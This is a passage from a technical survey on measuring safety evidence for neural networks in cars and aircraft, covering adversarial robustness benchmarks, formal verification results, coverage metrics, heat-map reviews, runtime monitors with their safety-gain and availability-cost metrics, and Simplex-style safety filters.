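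Good practice since then has been to assume that the attacker knows the defence, and to spend as much effort on breaking it as on building it. For routine comparisons, researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the tester no settings to choose. Researchers have tried it on more than 50 models, and the public ranking RobustBench uses it as its standard tool (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). One of AutoAttack's attacks, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when the gradient is misleading. But a fixed set of attacks isn't adapted to any particular defence, so an unusual defence still needs an attack designed for it.

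Comparing attacks can also reveal a misleading gradient. An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. If the first does worse, the gradient may be misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, checks for this kind of discrepancy before running its main tests. It also attacks each network under several definitions of a "small" change, because a network that resists slight changes to every pixel may still fail under large changes to a few.

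*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robustly trained classifiers from RobustBench with conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows the averages for three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger images in 1,000 classes. The last column shows how the robust classifiers' ordinary accuracy differs from that of the conventional networks.

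| Test | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, limit 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, limit 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network was 93.6% accurate on ordinary images and 75.28% accurate under attack, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images. Bunzel also reports larger accuracy losses, up to 29.5 points on average, but those compare each robust network with the best ordinary network of any design. The last column of the table is a fairer comparison, but it is still imperfect because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from other projects and had to use a related design for about half of the networks. With exact design matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls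 to 14.0 points.

Small shortcuts in testing also affect these figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computing time, and its accuracies were about half a point above the official ones, which is enough to change the order of a close ranking.

A larger doubt for cars is that the limit may not describe a realistic threat. Willers and colleagues consider printed patches especially relevant because an attacker can put one up in the street without hacking into the vehicle. Printed patches and reflective strips on a dark road both change parts of the image by far more than 8 steps, so robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure how well the detector handles them. An adversarially trained detector that loses several points of ordinary accuracy could miss more pedestrians in everyday driving, in exchange for protection against an attack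 that few cars will ever face.

### Formal verification

Formal verification can show that no harmful change exists, whereas an attack can only show that one does. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

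h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property to prove is that y stays below 1.5. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges shows only that y is between 0 and 2. In fact y never exceeds 1, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive, but the verifier loses this information when it adds the ranges. It can recover the information by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, h₂ is 0, and if x is at most 0, h₁ is 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases and the property holds. Each further neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases. The best verifiers reduce the need for splitting by using sloping lines as bounds, which preserve information about how neurons depend on one another.

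An annual competition tests which verification problems current tools can solve. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving that the required property held in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. One set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the set, with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

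The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. The same tool solved only 61.5% of the problems for two vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, and the type of network and the size of the input set matter at least as much. The object detection test used a much-reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 with images of 52 by 52 pixels. At least one box had to still show the same object with enough confidence, and α,β-CROWN proved this property in 66 of 72 cases.

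#### What a proof covers

A proof that small changes to an image won't change the network's label covers far more cases than testing could. If the limit is 1/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move one step up or down. This gives up to 3^3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. But these images all look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't extend to the next frame of a video. It also doesn't establish that the original label was right, or that a car relying on the network will brake in time.

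Realistic changes are harder to cover. One set of problems in the competition, for robots that move indoors, involves camera movements instead of changes to individual pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted 6, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set consists of traffic-sign classifiers, the best of which was 96% accurate on ordinary German signs. No tool proved any of the set's 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

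Verification is more useful for control networks, which often have only a few inputs. When the inputs are five numbers describing two aircraft, a property can cover a whole range of encounters. Some problems in the competition go further and require tools to determine whether a controller meets its safety conditions in every state within fixed bounds. Two tools solved all 80 problems in a set on the stability of a simulated drone flying in two dimensions. A second network, trained to imitate the physics, generates the drone's movements, so the proofs hold for the imitated physics, and someone still has to show how closely a real drone matches it.

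#### How the count of proofs misleads

The usual metric is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within a set limit alters the result. The score depends on the verifier and the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 2/255 and 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy was 66.0% for the first network and 60.3% for the second, a wider version of the first. But the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the first network and 14.3% for the second. If no change within the limit altered the result for any of these undecided images, the true figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would be more robust.

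Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper bounds on a network's robustness, so a report should give both for the same network. Figures for different networks are hard to compare. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the better of two networks trained for verification had a certified accuracy of 35.5% and an ordinary accuracy of only 57.2%. The leading network on RobustBench reached 75.28% under attack at the same limit, but its robustness was not proven.

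Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and the winner did so once, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Some problem sets can't expose such mistakes. The designers of the vision-transformer set, for example, had removed nearly every problem with a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that set, far more than any other tool, but a program that always answered "proven" would have scored the same. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, which is a reason to check its perfect score before relying on it.

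Even a correct verifier usually analyses a network as if its arithmetic were exact, whereas a car's computer rounds numbers. When the network only just meets or fails a property, the result can depend on the chip and the order of the calculations. The competition's organisers fixed the software version for checking counterexamples, which made the results repeatable but didn't remove the rounding problem. An engineer who relies on a proof should leave a margin for rounding and ideally have a second program check the proof. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs in future competitions.

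### Neuron coverage

Programmers measure how much of a program their tests have run. For a neural network this reveals almost nothing, since practically every image runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

NC = (neurons above t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

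Three networks had coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits. *DeepXplore* took this variation as a sign that the metric measures how thorough a test is, but variation alone doesn't show that a test with higher coverage finds more errors.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) examined that question with five networks and four datasets. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, to avoid counting the same cause of error repeatedly. In sets of natural images, they found no correlation between the leading coverage metrics and the number of faults. They explain that the analogy with software fails because inputs that run the same code tend to succeed or fail together, while two images that activate the same neurons need not. Earlier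 studies had often found a correlation because they used adversarial images, which disturb the activations and cause errors at the same time.

A measure of variety among the images did better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues passed each image through a separate, pretrained network to obtain a list of features, and put the lists into the rows of a matrix V. The geometric diversity of the set is the determinant

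G = det(V · Vᵀ)

The diversity measure G is 1 for two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 0.01 for the similar pair (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). Image sets with higher G tended to contain more faults, and testers could calculate G without running the network under test. The fault counts depend on the assumption that similar misclassified images have a common cause.

More elaborate coverage metrics also have problems. Neural Coverage, a metric from 2023, measures how widely the activations in each layer vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower it. If two images give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding images that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests at least as much. The metric's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the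 value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. They also object to equating coverage with fault-finding, because a few difficult images may reveal many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour.

Some evidence is more favourable. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that, in all the networks it examined, tests covering more of the pathways it had identified as critical failed more often. This supports looking for suspicious parts of a network, but it doesn't show that counting all neurons equally works. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that coverage-guided tests find fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, but adversarial training did not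 repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found. The two methods seem to expose different weaknesses, so coverage can still help generate additional tests. A coverage figure of 95% adds little to the evidence for safety, which comes from the errors those tests find and what the developers do about them.

### Heat maps

A heat-map review can fail because the map does not show what the network relies on, or because the reviewer draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate map, and these two problems need separate tests.

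To check the map, a tester can replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing anything the network has learned, and may just be tracing outlines in the image. Another check is to cover the highlighted pixels with grey and see whether the "pedestrian" score falls further than when the tester covers the same number of random pixels. This check can mislead, because an image with grey patches is unlike the training data, and that alone may lower the score.

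Testing whether maps help people find errors requires people, and asking them how convincing a map looks isn't enough. A better trial gives reviewers a mix of flawed and sound detectors, as in the earlier example, and compares those who see the maps with those who see only the images and the detector's outputs. The following results are invented:

| | Flawed detectors rejected | Sound detectors rejected |
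|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without heat maps | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Reviewers with heat maps | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Across all the detectors, the reviewers with maps made six wrong decisions and the others made five, so the maps may simply have made people more suspicious of every detector. Reporting only the results for the eight flawed detectors would hide this and make the maps look helpful. The added suspicion could still be worthwhile if releasing a flawed detector is much worse than delaying a sound one. The trial also has to include flaws the reviewers weren't told to expect, because in a real review they have to find problems nobody has described in advance.

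### What each metric can miss

The table matches each mechanism with the concern it mainly addresses and the metric discussed above.

| Mechanism | Safety concern | Metric | Known way of being misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Unreliable confidence | Expected and maximum calibration error | The result changes with the bins and the number of images, and missed pedestrians don't count |
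| Data augmentation | Brittleness | Mean corruption error, with ordinary error | Developers train on the corruptions used in the test |
| Adversarial training | Brittleness | Accuracy under attack, with ordinary accuracy | The attack is too weak or not adapted to the defence |
| Formal verification | Brittleness; for control networks, also unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Share of properties proven, with the share undecided | The input set is too small to matter, or the verifier has a bug |
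| Coverage-guided testing | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Distinct faults found | Testers report neuron coverage instead of faults |
| Heat-map review | Incomprehensible behaviour | Flawed and sound networks rejected, with and without maps | Testers count only the flawed networks, or ask whether the maps are convincing |

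## Measuring monitors that watch the network in operation

A pedestrian detector will miss some people on the road, however well engineers train and test it. A runtime monitor checks the detector as it runs and raises an alert when it classifies an output as unsafe to use, so that the car can brake or switch to a simpler controller. The monitor's value depends on which outputs it rejects and how the car then responds, but most published scores measure only the rejections.

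### Three kinds of monitor

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have developed monitors separately, often using conflicting terms. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors into three kinds by what each should detect. They built one of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

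An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended. The runway system's monitor uses six measurements, which an aircraft could get from a satellite receiver and motion sensors: distance from the runway, the vertical and sideways angles of the approach, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. It compares each with a fixed range, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles for distance and 10 degrees either way for roll. If any value is out of range, it rejects the image before the network processes it. Engineers can verify such rules like ordinary software, but the rules cover only what someone can write down and a sensor can measure. The runway system's ODD also required clear daylight, but the dataset contained no weather information, so the monitor did not check the weather.

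An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. For every training image, Dario and colleagues calculated the brightness, the saturation, the entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor calculates these properties for each new image, without using anything the network computes from it. It rejects the image if any property falls outside its limits.

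An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the particular network it watches is making a mistake. Dario and colleagues used a box monitor. They ran the training images through the network, recorded the numbers in its last layer before the output for every correct detection, and grouped these lists of numbers. The smallest and largest values at each position in a group form a box. Suppose a group contains three detections with the numbers (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6). Its box runs from 2 to 4 in the first position and from 5 to 7 in the second. The monitor accepts a new detection with (3, 6) but rejects one with (3, 9), unless another group's box contains it.

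Other OMS monitors reject low-confidence outputs, which works only if the confidence scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Some reject an output when several networks disagree on it or when it makes no physical sense, such as an object vanishing between frames.

The names for these monitors are not standard. Many papers call a box monitor an OOD detector. Dario and colleagues object to that name because an unusual value inside the network may come from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" in another sense, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's output relies. By that definition, an input can be out of scope even if the output is right. A safety document should therefore describe what its monitor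 checks as well as naming it.

All three monitors could miss a road worker in reflective strips at night. Darkness may lie within the ODD, and the image as a whole may be no darker or busier than other night-time images. If the detector then finds nobody, the box monitor has no detection to check. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, would call such an image a semantic shift, meaning a familiar class with unfamiliar attributes. Their example is a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that must then detect people in winter clothes. They distinguish this from covariate shift, such as fog or sensor noise, and from novelty, such as a dog on the road when the network has no class for dogs. The four image properties above are suited to detecting covariate shift and would not reveal unusual clothing.

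### Unlike inputs are not the same as errors

Networks often handle unusual images correctly and make mistakes on ordinary ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that was right on 93.7% of its ordinary test images, 80.4% when their brightness was doubled, and 37.9% when it was quadrupled. How much an image must differ from ordinary ones to count as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct outputs for each error it stopped, and one that accepted every ordinary image would let through the classifier's errors on 6.3% of them.

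They then calculated how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, which they could do without building one because they knew which images were OOD. They tried 27 combinations of ordinary and OOD images, with two networks each. The perfect detector did best when the OOD images belonged to novel classes, which the network cannot label correctly. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the experiments, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. It missed more when the OOD images came from changed lighting, blur or deliberate attacks.

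These results depend on the mix of images, and test sets usually contain a far higher share of novel images than a car encounters on the road. Take a network that misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images, and count every novel image as an error. In a test with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 novel images, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,063 errors, or 94%. If only 1% of images are novel, it catches about 14% of the errors.

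Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious when they counted the network's errors, but not when they counted unlike images, so ranking monitors by OOD detection can lead an engineer to choose the wrong one. They recommend judging every monitor by the errors it catches. They also found an easy way to improve box monitors, which is to leave out training images that the network gets wrong, because these stretch the boxes. In the example above, one wrong detection with the numbers (3, 12) would enlarge the box enough for (3, 9) to pass. Leaving out these images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were right.

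Counting errors also avoids a problem with the OOD detection rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that engineers can measure how often an OOD detector raises false alarms on ordinary data, but not what share of all unfamiliar inputs it would detect, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs. Simple ODD checks are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, an estimated half of all uses outside the intended scope occur because the car has left Germany. A position check recognises 99% of those, so it detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses if the estimate is right.

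### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and the threshold

Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

detection rate = (wrong outputs flagged) / (all wrong outputs)

false-alarm rate = (correct outputs flagged) / (all correct outputs)

A more sensitive threshold raises both the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags and the share of correct outputs that it flags. Plotting one share against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and researchers often report only the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

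The area under the ROC curve includes thresholds that no carmaker would use, so a monitor with a larger area can detect fewer errors at a usable threshold. Suppose monitor A gives 40% of the wrong outputs more suspicious scores than any correct output, and scores the other 60% as if they were correct. Its area is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Monitor B's curve rises in a straight line from zero to 90% detection at 20% false alarms, then in a second straight line to 100% detection at 100% false alarms, which gives an area of 0.85. If the car can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of correct outputs, A detects 41% of the errors and B detects 4.5%.

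Engineers may also be unable to find a good threshold even when the area is large. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tuned 24 monitors for image classifiers on one set of images and tested them on another that contained a particular threat, such as blur or an unknown class. The monitors did best when the tuning images included examples of that threat. But engineers who have such examples would normally train the network on them, and they need the monitor for threats they did not foresee. Without examples of the threat, tuning on ordinary images alone worked at least as well as adding a mixture of other threats.

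The quantity that engineers maximise when they tune the threshold matters too. Dang and colleagues began with the common F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with the share P of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In 116 of 864 runs, this led to a threshold that rejected every test image. Unbalanced tuning sets caused the problem. If 70% of the tuning images cause errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and a fairly high F1 of 0.82. Dang and colleagues then tried the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

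### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

None of these rates says what happens to the car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three quantities that do. (Joris Guérin, whose name this paper prints without the accent, also co-wrote the work on classifying, comparing and tuning monitors discussed above, so its agreement on how to judge them comes largely from one circle of researchers.)

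Their method gives each situation x two totals. The safety return R_S adds up how safe the system is at every later moment, and the mission return R_M adds up how much useful work it does. Let f be the network, m the monitor and f* an imaginary network that is always right. For n test situations, the estimates are:

safety gain = (1/n) Σᵢ [R_S(f with m, xᵢ) − R_S(f, xᵢ)]

residual hazard = (1/n) Σᵢ [R_S(f*, xᵢ) − R_S(f with m, xᵢ)]

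availability cost = (1/n) Σᵢ [R_M(f, xᵢ) − R_M(f with m, xᵢ)]

When the first two are added, the term for the monitored system cancels:

safety gain + residual hazard = (1/n) Σᵢ [R_S(f*, xᵢ) − R_S(f, xᵢ)]

The right-hand side is the hazard of the network without a monitor. Two monitors tested on the same network and data must therefore have the same sum, so a published table is easy to check.

Suppose an emergency brake has to decide 1,000 times whether to brake. Its detector misses a pedestrian in 50 of these situations and is correct in the other 950:

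| | Monitor raises an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a pedestrian | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Detector is correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |

In the simplest scoring, the safety return is 0 for a miss without an alert and 1 otherwise. It averages 0.95 without the monitor, 0.98 with it and 1 for a perfect network. The safety gain is therefore 0.03 and the residual hazard 0.02, which add up to the network's miss rate of 0.05. The mission return is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise, so the availability cost is 0.095. The detection rate is 0.03/0.05, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.095/0.95, or 10%.

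This scoring assumes that all misses are equally harmful, that every alert comes early enough, and that a false alarm causes delay but hurts nobody. It also assigns no penalty for rejecting a wrong output, although the car stops then too. If the car is already too close to stop in 6 of the 30 flagged situations, the gain falls to 0.024 and the residual hazard rises to 0.026. Guerin and colleagues designed the returns so that engineers can replace such assumptions with better ones, but they concede that nobody can calculate the returns exactly for most real systems. The averages also assume that the test situations represent the ODD, and they apply only to the tested network.

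It is also useful to compare the monitor with chance. The monitor in the example rejects 125 of 1,000 outputs. Rejecting 125 at random would catch about 6 of the 50 misses, a gain of 0.006, so the monitor does almost five times as well as chance.

### When misses are rare

In the example, 30 of the 125 alerts are right, or 24%. But a detector that misses pedestrians in 5% of situations is far too poor for a car. Suppose a better one misses them in 1 of every 10,000 situations, while the monitor still catches 60% of misses and raises false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. In a million situations, the detector makes 100 misses and the monitor flags 60 of them. The monitor also raises 99,990 false alarms on the 999,900 correct outputs, so only 60 of its 100,050 alerts are right, or about 1 in 1,670.

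The area under the curve is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common errors are. The safety gain falls from 0.03 to 0.00006, while the availability cost rises slightly to 0.09999. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.006%. A monitor can therefore do well on a test set where errors are common and still be unusable on the road.

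### What tests of monitors have found

Guerin and colleagues applied their metrics to three uses. The table shows how much the result depends on what counts as harm.

| Use | What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, monitor with its own features | Wrong class | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Image classifier, monitor with the classifier's features | Wrong class | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
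| Pedestrian braking | Detection error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian braking | Collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Unsafe landing zone accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not relevant |
| Drone landing | Danger of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not relevant |

The classifier worked on small images, some with altered brightness, and was wrong on 32.5% of all images. Its second monitor rejected 22.8% of the outputs and had a gain of 0.074. Rejecting the same share at random would have produced the same gain (0.228 × 0.325 = 0.074), so this monitor did no better than chance. The first monitor had a gain of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.158 from random rejection, but it rejected almost half of all outputs.

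In the braking test, a simulated pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in 53 runs with various image faults. The monitor looked for poor contrast and for boxes that appeared suddenly, and any alert stopped the car for the rest of the run. The monitor prevented only half of the collisions and cut driving time by 80%, although it seemed to remove three quarters of the hazard with little downside when judged frame by frame. False alarms occurred in 6.5% of a run's 220 frames, or about one frame in 15 if evenly spread, so the car seldom got far.

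#### Finding a runway

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The last column is derived from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images with an error |
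|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS (box) | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together the three monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors, but also 39% of those the network handled correctly. Since the network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, the ODD and OOD monitors hardly did better than random rejection. Of the images that all three monitors accepted, 17.7% still caused errors. The box monitor alone reduced the error rate on accepted images from 20.2% to 18.1%, and it rejected 11% of the images instead of 41%.

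The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the intended conditions, because the availability cost includes correct outputs from approaches that the designers never meant the system to handle. The three monitors catch the same errors slightly more often than they would by chance. Their combined gain is 0.097, and three monitors that caught errors independently would have reached about 0.102. Dario and colleagues instead compare the combined gain with the sum of the separate gains, 0.127, and value the monitors for complementing one another because the two figures are close.

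They then corrupted the images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor left no residual hazard in 6 of the 15 conditions. It rejected every image in five of these and 99.8% in the sixth, so a monitor that rejected everything would have done as well. The network was still right on 74% of the images with medium fog, but the monitor rejected four fifths of those. The monitor caught only 16% of the errors with medium frosted-glass blur, and the network was wrong less often on the images it rejected than on the average image.

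The box monitor performed worst under the strongest noise, where it rejected 6% of the wrong outputs and 46% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on corrupted images to its dependence on the network, which the corruption also disturbs. It may also be weak because it has nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because they consider such images rare in practice. This is reasonable when a faulty camera causes the corruption. However, they judge the monitored system's availability too low for safety-critical use even on the ordinary test images.

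#### A monitor that people can read

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor from rules that link driving conditions to a detector's errors. Its inputs are the weather, the type of road, the time of day and a few image properties, such as brightness and contrast. From about 6,100 street images, it formed ten groups of conditions and marked two as unreliable, one of which was clear nights on city streets with poor visibility in the image. Engineers can read such a rule and exclude these conditions from the operational design domain (ODD), which they cannot do with a box monitor.

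It did less well at catching errors. For hazardous misses, which here meant failing to detect a stopped car ahead, the results were:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alerts | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Readable rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

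The readable monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, yet Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that it increased safety more than other monitors did. They stress that it reduced availability only slightly and argue that little hazard was left to remove, but a monitor that never raised an alert would have had the same safety gain without reducing availability at all. The neural network monitor caught about 85% of the hazardous misses by rejecting more than three quarters of all images.

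The table also fails the check on the sums, since gain plus residual hazard ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057. For four of the five monitors, the figures fit the same 13 hazardous misses divided by two different numbers of images. Thirteen cases are too few to rank monitors anyway. The more basic limitation is that the rules don't use the detector's output, so two images from the same conditions get the same verdict even if the detector finds the stopped car in one and misses it in the other.

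### When rejecting an output causes harm

The drone in the third use looks for somewhere to land after losing track of its position. Its network labels each part of the camera image and proposes circular zones free of roads and buildings. The monitor re-examines each zone at full resolution and rejects those that seem to contain a forbidden area. If no zone remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

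The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when measured by zones, but about a third (0.108 out of 0.320) when measured by the place where the drone would land. The zone measure ignores false alarms, which reject good zones and can leave the drone with only worse options. Guerin and colleagues note that the safety gain is sometimes negative for this reason.

Needless braking can also injure people, for example when the car behind fails to stop. Let h be the probability that a false alarm causes as much harm as an unflagged miss. The safety gain in the running example becomes

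(30 − 95h) / 1,000

With h = 0.01, this is 0.029, so the harm from false alarms hardly matters. For the better detector, which misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the gain per million situations is 60 − 99,990h. With the same h, the monitor prevents 60 accidents and causes about 1,000. It does more harm than good if more than about 1 in 1,670 false alarms ends in an accident. A gentler response, such as slowing down, may reduce h, but it also prevents fewer accidents.

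### After the network is retrained

A monitor's detection rate depends on which errors the network makes, and retraining changes those errors. Suppose rain causes 40 of the 50 misses in the running example and reflective strips cause the other 10. The monitor flags 30 of the rain misses and none of the strip misses. After retraining, the detector misses 4 people because of rain and 25 because of strips. Total misses fall from 50 to 29, but the monitor flags only 3 of them, so unflagged misses rise from 20 to 26.

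Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in simulated driving. They saved a driving network at five successive stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor, which used lidar and fixed rules to brake before a collision. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios. The table compares the second and last versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

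| | Second version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The extra training made the network 26% safer without the monitor but 18% more dangerous with it. Across all four traffic levels, the average crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

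The cars in this experiment crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from a single training run, so Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. They let the monitor brake only in the two seconds before a crash they knew was coming, so it could not cause accidents. When they recorded its alerts without letting it brake, it raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of frames, or one every 10 to 25 seconds at ten frames a second.

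Their monitor did not use the network's internal values. A box monitor does, so retraining the network can also make its boxes obsolete, and engineers then have to rebuild them. The readable rules of Salvi and colleagues can keep learning from the new network's errors without starting over. In either case, someone has to measure the network and the monitor together again after every update, because a detection rate from the old version is not evidence about the new one.

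## Measuring filters that override a learned controller

A safety filter can avoid some of the retesting that a monitor needs after every update to the network. It checks each command from a learned controller, such as a steering angle or a braking force, and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. If it stops every unsafe command, safety doesn't depend on which commands the network produces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore points out that engineers need not verify the filter again when they change the controller. But the filter's guarantee depends on assumptions about the sensors and the vehicle, and it doesn't ensure that the machine does anything useful.

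### A controller, a checker and a backup

In the common design, a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command, and a checker predicts where the command would take the machine. If the prediction is unsafe, a simpler backup controller takes over. Some F-16 fighters have had such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

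The filter has to keep the machine in a safe set, which contains only states from which some available command can still prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because no braking can prevent the crash.

In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, the filter is a switch:

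u = u_network if the next state is in the safe set, otherwise u = u_backup

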